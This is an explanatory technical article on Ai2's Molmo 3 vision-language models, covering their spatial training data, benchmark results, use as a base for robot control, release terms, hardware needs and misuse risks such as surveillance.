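According to 智东西, Ai2 built Molmo3-SR, its training dataset for these questions, by calculating facts such as distances and visibility from 3D scenes. A language model then phrased the questions.

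In the example above, software would calculate the distances of 2 and 2.55 metres and record that the wooden chair is nearer. The language model would then write the question, "Which chair is closer to the door?" It writes only the question, so the answer doesn't depend on how well it judges distances. If it had to answer from the photograph instead, Molmo 3 would be trained on any mistakes the language model made.

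The method also makes it easy to ask many questions about one scene. Ten objects form 45 pairs, each with a distance, and comparing any two of those distances gives 990 possible questions, not counting those about visibility or direction. Most would be dull or repetitive, so choosing useful questions takes more work than finding answers.

Comparisons between similar distances can be labelled wrongly because 3D scans are inexact. If each measured distance has a typical random error of 5 centimetres, the difference between two independent distances has a typical error of about 7 centimetres. For chairs 2.00 and 2.03 metres from the door, the scan would give the wrong order about a third of the time. For a difference of 20 centimetres, this would happen only about once in 400 cases. Leaving out near ties therefore removes most of the wrong labels, but it also removes the hardest questions.

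The wording can introduce an error even when the geometry is correct. Suppose the software gives the language model a fact about one chair, and the model calls that chair "the chair by the window". If two chairs stand by the window, the stored answer may be right for the intended chair but wrong for the one a reader would choose. The description therefore has to fit exactly one object in the scene.

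A model can also guess the answers to some questions without seeing the picture, such as whether a ceiling lamp hangs higher than a table. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which presents a test of visual perception, notes that models can partly solve some existing benchmark questions from language patterns or quirks of the questions. Software that generates questions can counter this by balancing the answers. If the question is whether a red chair or a wooden one is nearer, it can select equal numbers of scenes for each answer. Testing a model on the same questions without the pictures would show how much it can still guess.

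### Several questions for each visual input

Merging questions about the same images, about 2.3 to a training example, spares the vision encoder repeated work. It also shortens the input to the language backbone, by an amount we can estimate from token counts. If the visual input takes *V* tokens and each question with its answer takes *T*, then *n* separate examples take

n(V + T)

tokens, while one merged example takes

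V + nT

If a photograph takes 1,300 tokens and each question with its answer takes 50, then 2.3 questions per photograph need 3,105 tokens as separate examples and 1,415 as one merged example, a saving of 54%. The saving is larger for longer visual inputs. For a set of eight such photographs, it would be about 56%, close to the maximum of 57% for this number of questions.

When several questions share one sequence, an earlier answer can reveal a later one. For example, if an earlier answer gives the distance from each chair to the door, the model can answer a later question about which chair is nearer without using the picture. An attention mask can prevent this by letting the tokens of each question and its answer attend to the images but not to the other questions and answers.

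Ai2 compared two training runs of 1,000 steps each, one with several questions merged into each example and one with a single question per example. According to 智东西, the merged version averaged 58.3 on seven spatial tests, and the other averaged 56.0.

A step is one update of the model's parameters, calculated from a batch of examples. Two runs with the same number of steps and the same batch size process the same number of visual inputs, but not necessarily the same number of questions. With 100 examples in a batch, both runs would process 100,000 visual inputs in 1,000 steps, but the merged run would learn from about 230,000 answers and the other from 100,000.

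Each step would still take a similar amount of computation because, with the token counts above, a merged example is only about 5% longer than an example with one question. The experiment therefore supports merging as a way to get more out of a given amount of computation, but it doesn't show that the model learns more from a question when that question shares an example with others.

To test that, Ai2 could run the unmerged version for 2,300 steps, so that both versions learn from the same number of answers. The longer run would take more than twice as much compute, but it would also include 2.3 times as many visual inputs and could well score higher. In the DepthLM experiments, the variety of pictures mattered more than the number of labels on each one.

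Questions about the same room also overlap in what they teach. A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much. If *n* observations in a group have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, an illustrative value, 2.3 questions about one room would be worth about 1.4 questions about different rooms. That is still a good return for 5% more tokens.

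The gain of 2.3 points is modest but probably real. With 1,000 questions in each of the seven tests, each average would have a standard error of only about 0.6 points. Repeating both runs would make the result more convincing. Over a full training run, the difference in accuracy might shrink because both versions could eventually go through every question, but the reduction in computation would remain.

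### Scores on the spatial tests

The finished 4B model averages 64.5 on seven spatial reasoning benchmarks, according to Local Model Watch, compared with 55.1 for Qwen3.8-27B, which has more than six times as many parameters. On Ai2's tests of depth and distance, the 4B model leads Qwen3.8-27B by more than 40 points.

Several things could make the lead smaller here. Many spatial questions ask only for a comparison, so a model can answer them without judging distances in metres accurately. General models are also trained on many questions about pictures. The seven benchmarks may also come from outside Ai2, since spatial question answering isn't among the main tasks that 智东西 lists for Ai2's eleven new benchmarks. If so, Molmo 3 benefits less from being tested on its own developer's benchmarks.

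Guessing can compress the gap as well. On a multiple-choice test, a model that guesses at random still gets a share *g* of the questions right. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* and guesses the rest, its score *s* gives

k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

Scores of 64.5 and 55.1 would correspond to answering about 53% and 40% of questions correctly without guessing if each question had four options, or 29% and 10% if each had two. The seven tests may well mix formats, so these figures only illustrate that a 9-point lead can reflect a larger difference in ability.

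A model can also lead on average over seven tests while trailing on some of them. Molmo 3 4B would have roughly the same lead if it were 20 points ahead on four tests and 5 points behind on the other three. A developer who needs a model to judge directions from someone else's viewpoint, for example, would learn more from a test of that skill than from the average.

If the short training runs were scored on the same seven tests, both had already passed Qwen3.8-27B's 55.1 after 1,000 steps, so a fairly small amount of suitable training would have been enough to overtake a much larger model. Early in such training, the model is probably learning, in part, the form of the questions and the expected answers. The further rise to 64.5 is harder to explain by familiarity with the format, although the finished model also had much more training of other kinds.

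Local Model Watch gives this average only for the 4B model, so it is unclear whether a larger language backbone helps more with these questions than with depth. The 8B model beats Qwen3.8-27B in all 13 of Ai2's capability groups, so if these tests form one of those groups, it also scores above Qwen's 55.1.

In the announcement that らぼまる quotes, Ai2 claims a lead over closed models on depth but not on these questions. It doesn't claim one on 2D pointing either, and Gemini 4 Argon scored higher than Molmo 3 8B on that task, so at least one closed model is probably ahead on these questions too.

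The 64.5 can't be used to measure Ai2's improvement over Molmo2-ER, an earlier variant trained for embodied reasoning, because the 63.8 that Ai2 reported for that model was an average over 13 benchmarks.

### Why more reasoning may not help

Many models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This helps a great deal in mathematics, where the problem's text contains everything the model needs and each step can build on the last. But when the question is about a photograph, the model can misperceive the image and then reason correctly from that mistake.

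Suppose a question requires three facts from the picture, such as the positions of two chairs and a door. If the model gets each fact right 85% of the time and then reasons correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it answers correctly in

0.85³ × 0.90 ≈ 0.55

or 55% of cases. Perfect reasoning would raise this only to 61%. Raising the accuracy of each fact to 95%, with the reasoning unchanged, would raise it to 77%.

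Information theory sets a more general limit. Let *S* be the scene, *F* the features that the encoder extracts from the picture, and *A* an answer that depends on the scene only through those features. Then

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; F)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Reasoning can make better use of the features, for instance by comparing a chair with the door frame beside it, but it can't restore a detail that the encoder has lost. A system that can crop and enlarge part of the photograph gets round this, since it encodes that part again and obtains new features.

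Qwen3.8-27B's results fit this account. Even with thinking mode on, it did badly on Ai2's test of the distance between two points. It scored much higher on the spatial questions, perhaps because reasoning helps more when a question involves comparisons and general knowledge. Running the same tests with thinking off would show how much it contributes.

Current models' problems with perception extend well beyond 3D. *HumanSightBench* tests models on 2,876 short-answer questions that people find easy, in categories ranging from reading text to visual tracking, and finds consistent weaknesses. According to the paper, scores on broader benchmarks combine perception with language understanding, prior knowledge and reasoning. The same is true of the seven spatial tests. If a model wrongly says that the red chair is nearer, the answer alone doesn't show whether it misjudged the depth, picked the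 wrong chair or misunderstood the question.

A developer can partly diagnose a wrong answer by asking Molmo 3 to point to both chairs and the door, then asking for their depths and the distances between them. If the points are right but the distances are wrong, the problem is probably measurement. If the distances are right and the verbal answer is still wrong, the model has failed to connect its skill at measuring with its skill at answering questions. Training one set of parameters on both kinds of task encourages this connection but doesn't guarantee it.

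### General images and long videos

Wiggers writes that Molmo 3 retains Molmo 2's general image and video skills, but Local Model Watch notes small drops on long videos, without giving their size. The two generations have similar components, so the most likely cause is a change in training. Ai2 kept Molmo 2's data in the mix, but alongside a great deal of new material. Molmo3-SR alone would make up about 12% of the second stage's 22.32 million examples if Ai2 counted its questions after merging them.

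Understanding of long videos is vulnerable to this competition because the model has to relate moments far apart in a long sequence. Captions and questions about single photographs don't train this skill, and the new spatial questions about small sets of images train it only a little. A skill that appears in many kinds of training example, such as recognising a chair, is easier to preserve.

The limit of 128 frames per training sequence also restricts what any model can learn about brief events in long videos. If the frames are spread evenly over a 10-minute video, they are 4.7 seconds apart, so an event that lasts 2 seconds has only a 43% chance of appearing in any of them. In an hour-long video, the frames are 28 seconds apart and the chance falls to 7%. The limit would help explain a decline from Molmo 2 only if Molmo 2 had trained on more frames.

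Wide gaps between frames also make it harder to follow objects. A cat crossing a room appears in many positions along the way at two frames a second, but at one frame every 4.7 seconds it may be on the floor in one frame and on the bed in the next. If there are two grey cats, the model has no continuous path to show which one moved, so it may count the same cat twice or treat both as one.

Users can avoid some of this by cutting a long video into clips. A 10-minute video makes ten one-minute clips, and each fits within the limit because it needs 120 frames at two frames a second. This works well for finding the moment when a cat jumps onto the table, but less well for checking whether the person who left the keys there came back for them. The departure and the return may fall in different clips, and the user or other software then has to establish that both show the same person.

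## Showing where to act, and serving as a base for robot control

Besides answering questions about a scene, Molmo 3 can show a user where to act in it. Ai2's training dataset for this skill, DoPoints, pairs each step of a task with a place and a direction of movement. In an example 智东西 describes, the labels for cleaning a toilet mark where to grip the brush handle and which way to scrub.

Local Model Watch says Molmo 3 can also point to places to grasp or press. Researchers call these possibilities for action "affordances". Finding them is one of the main uses of pointing in robotics. When Ai2 released MolmoPoint in March, its first example was pointing to where a robot should grasp a mug.

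The direction of an action is harder to express than its location. Neither 智东西 nor Local Model Watch says whether Molmo 3 gives the direction as an arrow on the picture or as a direction in space. An arrow on the picture can be ambiguous. Suppose a drawer handle is 2 metres in front of the camera and half a metre to the right, and the focal length is 866 pixels. Pulling the drawer out by 30 centimetres, parallel to the camera's axis, moves the handle 38 pixels to the right in the picture. Sliding the handle about 9 centimetres sideways would produce the same arrow. A robot could resolve the ambiguity with the surface normal of the drawer front, since drawers open along it.

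### Human labels and model-made labels

A model wrote the steps of each task in DoPoints, and 552 people then marked the places and movements. They produced about 141,000 points, or roughly 255 per person.

A model could have labeled the pictures much more cheaply than people. Ai2 tested this by fine-tuning one model on human labels and another on model-made labels. According to 智东西, the model trained on human labels scored 74.0 for movement direction on pictures of tasks, and the one trained on model-made labels scored 50.5.

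智东西 doesn't define the score. It presumably depends on the angle *θ* between the predicted direction and the correct one, but there are several ways to turn an angle into a score. One is to count the share of answers with *θ* below a limit. For arrows on a picture and a limit of 45°, a random arrow would pass 25% of the time, so 50.5 would be about twice as good as guessing. Another is to average

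(1 + cos θ) / 2

which is 1 for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an arrow at right angles to the correct one and 0 for the opposite direction. A random arrow would then average 50 points out of 100, and the model-made labels would have taught practically nothing about direction.

By either definition a gap of 23.5 points is large, and human labels removed nearly half of the shortfall from a perfect score. A model can write "pull the drawer open" without knowing which way that is in a particular photograph. The same instruction can mean pulling left in a photograph taken from one side and right in one taken from the other. Written instructions rarely come with arrows, so a model has had little chance to learn how the words correspond to directions in an image.

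Synthetic labels can still be useful. The answers in Ai2's synthetic spatial question-answering data, for example, come from scene geometry. In DoPoints, people supply the spatial part because software has no formula for the best way to hold an object such as a brush.

Some of the gap may come from the test. If people also marked the test's correct answers, a model trained on human labels would learn their habits as well as the skill. For example, scrubbing left works as well as scrubbing right, but a test with only one correct direction would count the other as 180° off. The result also depends on which model made the labels and how many it made. For the price of 141,000 human-labeled points, a model could probably label millions of pictures, and the extra variety might offset some random errors but not a consistent bias.

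智东西 reports a score only for direction. General models already point well, so it might be cheaper to have a model mark the places and have people draw only the movements.

### How a VLM becomes a robot controller

A robot's motors need a stream of numbers, such as the target angle of every joint 30 times a second, so a point and an arrow are not enough to drive them. A two-armed robot with six joints and a gripper on each arm needs 14 numbers at a time, or 420 a second. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output these numbers. It takes camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and usually the current angles of the joints.

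Training a VLA requires demonstrations. Typically a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while software records the images and the movements. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the recorded movements when given the images and the instruction. Demonstrations are slow to collect, so developers start from a VLM that has already learned what cups and shelves look like from millions of ordinary images.

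The simplest way to add movements to a VLM is to turn them into tokens. *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* (Fang, Duan et al., 2026) describes how Ai2's robot model from May 2026 does this. If each number describing a movement had its own token, the language backbone would need to run 420 times for each second of movement. MolmoAct2 instead compresses a whole second at once. Software converts the path of each joint into slow and fast components, much as audio compression does with sound. Robot arms mostly move smoothly, so many of the fast components round to zero. The software then replaces common combinations of the rounded values with single tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048.

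Representing movements as tokens lets the model learn them with the same training formula as words. But rounding movements to tokens loses some precision, and the backbone must produce the tokens one at a time. Fang and colleagues therefore attach a second network, the action expert, which outputs continuous numbers for the whole movement at once.

The action expert uses a technique called flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement. In training, the software takes a recorded movement *a* and some noise *ε*, and mixes them according to a number *t* between 0 and 1:

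x = (1 − t)ε + ta

The expert receives *x*, *t* and what the backbone has computed from the pictures and the instruction. It learns to predict the velocity *a* − *ε*, which leads from the noise to the movement. If the correct value for one joint is 0.6 and the noise is −0.4, the velocity is 1. When controlling the robot, the expert could start from −0.4 and add a tenth of its predicted velocity ten times, ending at 0.6 if its predictions are right.

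Starting from noise helps when there are several good movements. An arm can go round a cup on the left or right, but a network trained to predict the average demonstration would steer straight into the cup. With flow matching, some starting noise produces a path to the left and some produces a path to the right.

The action expert has 36 layers, as many as the backbone, and each one reads the attention keys and values from the corresponding backbone layer. When Fang and colleagues first attached the expert, they kept its training signal from changing the backbone, so that the untrained expert wouldn't disrupt the working backbone. They dropped this protection when adapting the model to a particular robot, because it no longer consistently helped.

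### From MolmoAct to MolmoAct2

Ai2 released its first vision-language-action model, MolmoAct, in August 2025. The AI Economy's *Ai2 Bets on MolmoAct to Help Robots Navigate the Real World* reports that it has seven billion parameters and was trained on about 12,000 robot episodes from real environments. Ai2 argued that written language is a poor medium for reasoning about movement, and compared using it to learning a dance move from a book.

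MolmoAct therefore generates two other kinds of token before its action tokens, according to the news summary *MolmoAct introduces action reasoning models for more explainable robot control*. Depth tokens describe the shape of the scene, and a trace then shows the planned path, so a person can see where the arm is about to go. In simulation, MolmoAct scored 70.5% on SimplerEnv's visual-matching tasks without training on them and averaged 86.6% on LIBERO.

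For the next version, Ai2 first improved the underlying VLM. Molmo2-ER, where ER stands for embodied reasoning, is a 4-billion-parameter Molmo 2 trained further on about 3.3 million examples covering distances, directions, free space, pointing and the relation between different camera views. Fang and colleagues trained it for 20,000 steps almost entirely on this new data, then for 1,500 steps on a mixture that brought back Molmo 2's general data. They tried several proportions and found that equal shares of new and general data, with text as the remaining 8%, gave the best balance.

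This raised the average on 13 embodied-reasoning benchmarks from 46.8% to 63.8%, but the gains were uneven:

| Benchmark | Molmo 2 (%) | Molmo2-ER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, spatial questions about video | 26.1 | 74.5 |
| Where2Place, pointing to free space | 18.0 | 54.0 |
| SAT, movement and changes of viewpoint | 50.0 | 78.0 |
| Point-Bench, pointing | 76.9 | 77.3 |
| OpenEQA, open questions about surroundings | 46.9 | 44.7 |
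| Average of all 13 | 46.8 | 63.8 |

The three largest gains are on benchmarks with closely related training data. The new training data includes sets from the papers that introduced SAT and Where2Place, and two sets of spatial video questions with "VSI" in their names. Without these three benchmarks, the average gain falls from 17 points to about 11, which is still substantial. Related data doesn't guarantee a gain, since the mixture also included RefSpatial examples and the score on the RefSpatial benchmark stayed at 52.5%.

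Molmo2-ER averaged higher than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 with thinking on (61.3%) and GPT-5 (57.9%). Both closed models were already months old by then, and both still beat it on several individual tests. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B, an open-weight model of the same size, averaged 59.0%, so most of Molmo2-ER's 17-point gain only brought it level with that model.

MolmoAct2 then added about 147,000 robot demonstrations, 12 times as many as MolmoAct had. Ai2 collected 34,500 of them, totaling over 720 hours, using a two-armed robot setup that costs less than $6,000. They cover tasks such as folding clothes and scanning groceries. The rest came from two public collections, which Ai2 filtered to get about 38,000 demonstrations on cheap hobby arms and 75,000 on a laboratory arm.

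Many of the public recordings came with useless instructions, such as "Test run". Fang and colleagues gave frames from each recording to Qwen3.5-27B and had it write a new instruction, which roughly doubled the number of different instructions to 146,485. Model-made labels were a sensible choice because the recordings lacked a description in words. The movements came from people, as they did in DoPoints.

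Fang and colleagues also trained a variant, MolmoAct2-Think, that estimates depth before acting, as MolmoAct does, but faster. It divides the picture into a 10-by-10 grid and gives each cell one of 128 depth codes. Most of the scene stays still, so the model predicts new codes only for cells whose pixels have changed and reuses the rest. If the arm passes through 15 cells, the backbone generates 15 depth codes instead of 100. The training codes came from a specialist depth model, Depth Anything V2, so this is another case where synthetic labels were good enough.

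MolmoAct2 outperformed strong VLAs, including Physical Intelligence's π0.5, on seven benchmarks, some simulated and some with real robots. The whole system changed between the two generations, so this result can't show how much of the improvement came from the better VLM.

A later Ai2 model gives more direct evidence that the starting point matters. Ai2's *MolmoMotion* (2026) introduces a version of Molmo 2 that predicts how points in a scene will move in 3D, on the grounds that a robot reaching for a cup has to anticipate how the cup will move. Ai2 built a robot policy, a model that chooses the robot's movements, from this version and tested the policy on picking up objects and putting them down in MolmoSpaces, a collection of simulated environments. It succeeded 76.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a policy that started from Molmo 2, and it learned faster. But forecasting motion is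 closer to controlling a robot than estimating depth is, so Molmo 3's 3D training might not help as much.

### Molmo 3 as a base for a VLA

Ai2 has tried Molmo 3 4B as a base for robot control. According to Faisal, it matched Qwen models of similar size on standard robot-manipulation benchmarks and did better on tasks that need spatial reasoning. Local Model Watch also mentions the experiment, but neither source names the benchmarks or the Qwen models, gives success rates, or says whether the robots were simulated or real.

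Simulation seems more likely, because common benchmarks such as LIBERO are simulated and comparing several models on physical robots takes a lot of supervised time. Whether the tests were simulated also affects how to interpret "matched". A simulator can run thousands of trials, but with only 50 per model and a success rate around 70%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a real advantage of that size could easily look like a tie.

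Given Molmo 3's large lead over Qwen3.8-27B in depth estimation, one might have expected more than a tie on the standard tests. A likely reason is that a robot can often do without a general sense of depth. If a level camera is a height *h* above a table, an object that touches the table *v* pixels below the centre of the picture has a depth of

Z = f h / v

If the focal length is 866 pixels, the camera is 60 centimetres above the table and the object appears 400 pixels below the image centre, the object's depth is 1.30 metres. As long as the camera and table don't move, each position in the image corresponds to one place on the table. A VLA can learn from demonstrations which movement goes with each position, regardless of what its base model had learned about distances.

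Raising the camera by 10 centimetres breaks this shortcut. An object at the same position in the picture is now 1.52 metres away, and the learned movement stops about 22 centimetres short. A model that can estimate depth from other cues is more likely to adjust. The same applies when objects stand on boxes or shelves of different heights. If the tasks Faisal calls spatial include changes like these, Molmo 3's advantage on them makes sense.

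Training on demonstrations could also weaken the base model's existing skills. To prevent this, 10% of the examples in MolmoAct2's robot training were ordinary images, video and text. If Ai2 trained Molmo 3 4B only on robot data, the model may have lost some of its skill at judging depth before the test. Ai2 could check by running Depth-Eval, its depth benchmark, again on the finished VLA.

The experiment would be most informative if every base model had the same action expert, demonstrations and number of training steps. A comparison with Molmo2-ER would also show whether Molmo 3's new data on depth, surfaces and matching points adds anything for robots beyond Ai2's earlier embodied training.

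### Using the released models with a robot

The released Molmo 3 models do not output robot actions. The model cards rule out direct action prediction, and Ai2's collection page listed the two VLMs but no robot version on the day of release. Molmo 3 can show which way to move a toilet brush, for example, but a person or other software has to carry out the movement.

A developer who wants a VLA has to add an action output and train the model. For MolmoAct2, for example, the two general stages of robot training took about 8,060 hours of computation on Nvidia H100 chips, and adapting it to the two-armed robot took another 2,300. The total is almost a week on 64 chips, not counting the time needed to collect demonstrations. Adapting an existing VLA to one robot and a few tasks takes much less computation.

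The alternative is to use Molmo 3 only for perception and leave the movements to conventional planning software. The model marks the brush handle and estimates its depth and the direction its surface faces. The planner then calculates how the joints should move to reach it. This requires no robot training, but the estimates have to be accurate enough for the gripper to grasp the handle. At 1 metre, an estimate 20 centimetres too long still passes Ai2's depth test, but a gripper sent to that spot would miss the handle.

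Other developers start from different kinds of model. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presents an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, built on a model trained mainly on video. It predicts the robot's next action together with the resulting state of the scene. Video shows how things move when someone pushes or pours them, which Molmo 3's labels for depth and surfaces do not. In September, FLUX 3 Action had the highest success rate on RoboLab-120, a leaderboard for robot control, with less than half the parameters of the previous best open model.

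General models may also become usable controllers. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The results were remarkably good after five iterations. GPT-6 Astra's weak score on Ai2's distance test evidently doesn't rule out useful control when the model can check the result and try again. Speed is a bigger obstacle, and Black Forest Labs considers frontier reasoning systems too large and slow for much practical robot work. Slow responses matter less for painting than for tasks like pouring tea, where the robot has to react before the cup overflows.

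## What was released, on what terms and with what risks

Developers who want to build on Molmo 3 can download both models, whose weights Ai2 published immediately. Wiggers announced "open weights, data, and code", but the training code and at least some of the data were still to come on 4 December, the date of the latest reports, so nobody outside Ai2 could yet repeat the training.

### What was available

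| Part | 3 December | Latest reports, 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4B and 8B on Hugging Face | No change |
| Inference code | In the model repositories | Also a version for vLLM |
| Training code | Announced, with a GitHub page | Still to come |
| Training datasets | Announced, but none in the collection | Some still to come |
| Benchmarks | None in the collection | No report of a release |
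| Technical report | Linked from the announcement | No change |
| Demo | 8B model on the Ai2 Playground | No change |

Early reports conflict on whether Ai2 released the data and training code with the weights. Local Model Watch wrote that it did, as the announcement implies. But 智东西 noted that the training code was not yet on GitHub, and Faisal found datasets still listed as forthcoming. Ai2 has separate data collections for Molmo 2, MolmoPoint and MolmoWeb 2 on Hugging Face, but had none for Molmo 3 on the day of release.

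Part of the training mix was already public, because the second stage reuses Molmo 2's fine-tuning data. The new 3D material is not public, and it matters most for checking the 3D results.

Ai2 has released models in instalments before. When it released the first Molmo in 2024, TechTarget reported that some weights, inference code and demos were available, with the training data and source code to come later. Ai2 has since published that data as PixMo. It released Molmo 2 with its datasets and evaluation tools, and The Robot Report wrote that the training code would follow soon. It did, and *Molmo 2*, Ai2's guide to the model's code, now covers training as well as use. Given this record, Ai2 will probably release the rest of Molmo 3, though it has given no date in the announcement or to the press.

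Users can run Molmo 3 with Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, or with vLLM, a program for serving a model to many users at once. For now, Transformers needs a setting called `trust_remote_code`, which lets it run Python files from Ai2's model repository on the user's own machine. The weights are in the safetensors format, which holds only numbers and can't carry a program, but the Python files can do anything the user can. A careful user reads these files first and then sets Transformers to load only that version, so that later changes to the repository don't run unnoticed. The setting should become unnecessary once Transformers supports Molmo 3 directly, which Local Model Watch says is in progress.

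### What the licence permits

Ai2 released the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the work. People who pass it on must include the licence, keep the notices and mark the files they changed. The licence also covers any patents the contributors hold on the work, but a user who sues, claiming that the work infringes a patent, loses that protection. The work comes with no warranty.

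In the model card, Ai2 says it intends the models for research and education and asks users to follow its Responsible Use Guidelines. Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict the purpose of use, so a company could probably sell a room-measuring app that includes Molmo 3 without breaching the licence, even though this goes beyond the use Ai2 intended. らぼまる advises commercial users to check the licence first, which is sensible.

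Ai2 relies mostly on persuasion to discourage misuse, while some other AI developers forbid certain uses in the licence, which gives them a legal claim against users who ignore the ban. The difference may be small in practice, since developers can't sue over violations they don't know about.

Molmo 3 builds on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and Google's SigLIP 2, which are also released under Apache 2.0, so neither adds stricter terms. Licensing the datasets could be more complicated because other groups may own many of the pictures behind the 3D labels. If so, Ai2 may have to publish only its labels and leave users to get the pictures themselves.

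### What it takes to run

Ai2 recommends a graphics processor (GPU) with at least 16 GB of memory for the 4B model and 24 GB for the 8B. Some high-end gaming cards have 24 GB.

Ai2's example code stores each parameter in two bytes. Hugging Face lists about 5 billion parameters for the smaller model and 9 billion for the larger, so their weights take about 10 GB and 18 GB. The recommended memory for each model leaves about 6 GB for everything else.

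Much of that goes to the attention keys and values of every token, which the language backbone stores so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new word. Both Qwen3 backbones have 36 layers, and each layer keeps 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value. One token therefore needs

2 × 36 × 1,024 × 2 bytes ≈ 147,000 bytes

The photograph of the cats, at about 1,300 tokens, takes 0.2 GB. A video of 128 frames or a set of eight such photographs takes 1.5 GB. A video of 384 frames would take 4.6 GB, leaving little of the 6 GB for the intermediate results of the calculation. This is why Ai2 says that long videos and large sets of images need more memory. This part of the memory use is the same for both models, since their backbones store the same amount per token.

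Storing each parameter in one byte would halve the space for the weights and let the 8B model fit on a 16 GB card. People routinely do this with text models, with little loss of quality. Users would have to test whether the rounding also has little effect on the model's estimates in metres.

Adapting the model takes much more memory than running it. Ordinary training stores the weights, the direction in which to change each one, and running averages of past changes, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter. The 4B model therefore needs 80 GB and the 8B model 144 GB, not counting memory for images. Developers with one GPU usually freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones. Until Ai2 publishes its training code, they also have to write their own, including the scoring rules used to train the model to point and draw masks.

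### What an outsider can check

With the weights alone, anyone can test the largest claim. On Depth-Eval, Molmo 3 8B leads Gemini 4 Argon by 21 points. Suppose a researcher photographs 200 scenes, measures the distance to one point in each with a tape, and puts the same questions to both models. If their true accuracies were 83% and 62%, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of

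√(0.83 × 0.17 / 200 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 percentage points. A real lead of 21 points would stand out clearly, and these pictures couldn't have been in anyone's training data. The researcher could also keep the downloaded copy of Molmo 3 and repeat the test years later, whereas Google can change or withdraw Gemini 4 Argon at any time.

Access to the weights also lets researchers study the model's internal computations. They could test whether the encoder's features already contain the distance to a cat or whether the backbone computes it. The answer would help explain why the 4B model performs about as well as the 8B.

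The benchmarks would let outsiders repeat Ai2's own scores and add missing comparisons, such as the score from always giving the same answer. They could check the datasets for label errors and for overlap with the test pictures, and use the training code to rerun experiments. A full training run is expensive, but the comparison between merged and single questions took only 1,000 steps per version, so a university group might manage it. A rerun would only need to reach similar scores, because small differences in hardware and in the order of examples make an exact copy of the weights unrealistic.

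All of this concerns only the training that Ai2 did. Alibaba and Google have released the weights of Qwen3 and SigLIP 2, but not the text and pictures they trained them on. Suppose Molmo 3 placed every cat 10% too far away. The cause could be an error in Ai2's depth labels, or a wrong estimate of cat size carried over from Qwen3 or SigLIP 2. A researcher with all of Ai2's data could check the labels, but not the data used to train the other two models.

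Molmo 2's Olmo-based variant, Molmo 2-O, went further towards full openness. *Olmo 3* offers what Ai2 calls the entire model flow, with "full traceability back to training data", so a researcher can look for the text behind a model's answer. Molmo 2-O was still not fully open, because it uses Google's SigLIP 2 to process images.

Molmo 3 is the first generation of Molmo without an Olmo version. Accuracy may be part of the reason. VentureBeat's *Ai2's Molmo 2 shows open source models can rival proprietary giants* quotes Ai2 describing the Qwen-based 8B version of Molmo 2 as its "best overall model for video grounding and QA". Once the data and training code are out, another group could use them to train an Olmo version of Molmo 3, which would also show how much of Molmo 3's performance depends on Qwen3.

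### Ai2's case for openness

Molmo 3 was the last of four releases in a week that Ai2 called "Beyond the Model". The first, on 30 November, was Olmicro, a set of five language models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that share one design and training method. Ai2 saved copies of them throughout training, so researchers can see when a skill first appears or restart training from an earlier point with different data.

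The next day, Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, a research agent that searches for documents and writes up what it finds. According to *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, outsiders get the weights, the training software and the simulated search environments so that they can reproduce the training. Simulation also makes this affordable, since Ai2 paid $17.52 in search fees in one experiment instead of $4,548 on the live web. On 2 December, Ai2 released MolmoWeb 2, a family of agents that operate websites. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* lists the weights, the training data, the software that generated the data, the training code and the test software, all released together.

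Molmo 3's initial release was therefore less complete than the one before it. One likely reason is the size of its training data. MolmoWeb 2's browsing dataset has about 34,000 examples, while the second stage of Molmo 3's training uses 22.32 million, many of them with labels from other groups' data.

In its post for the week, Ai2 argues that researchers need to be able to understand how AI systems work as well as use them. It says they should be able to study how abilities develop and adapt the methods behind them. According to Ai2, its open releases have already let independent researchers "uncover problems that would otherwise remain hidden in black-box AI systems". Its examples are unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of a model's reasoning, and the reuse of human-written text.

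These examples are good evidence for openness, but at least three of the four come from work on Olmo, whose training data anyone can search. Tracing a model's reasoning to its origins is much harder when the backbone is Qwen3. The argument applies better to Molmo 3's new skills, because Ai2 trained those itself. Once it publishes the data, outsiders will be able to study those skills from the labeled data through to the evaluation scores.

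### Misuse and excluded uses

In the model card, which also gives the licence, Ai2 warns that someone could use Molmo 3 to watch people without their consent or to select targets for weapons, because it can find and follow people and objects. Ai2 says it can't monitor what happens to the weights after people download them, and that anyone who deploys the model has to add safeguards and test them.

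Surveillance is the more immediate worry. Older tracking software usually recognised a fixed list of things, such as "person" or "car". Molmo 3 accepts a plain English description, so the owner of a few cameras could ask it to follow the woman with the yellow backpack without first collecting pictures of her. The 4B model runs on a single GPU next to the cameras, so no outside company would be in a position to notice or refuse the request. However, Meta's SAM 3 already tracks objects from short phrases, and Molmo 3 performs worst on long videos. The release probably makes this kind of surveillance somewhat easier and cheaper rather than newly possible.

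In targeting, too, finding and following objects are likely to matter more than the new 3D skills. For an object 100 metres away, any estimate between 80 and 125 metres passes Ai2's depth test, and armies already have laser rangefinders that are far more exact.

Training a model to refuse would do little against either risk. MolmoWeb 2 refuses 95.5% of the harmful requests in one test, but those requests, such as help with fraud, are recognisable from their wording. A stalker and a film editor could both ask a model to "point to the man in the grey coat", and the wording would not show which request was harmful. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing.

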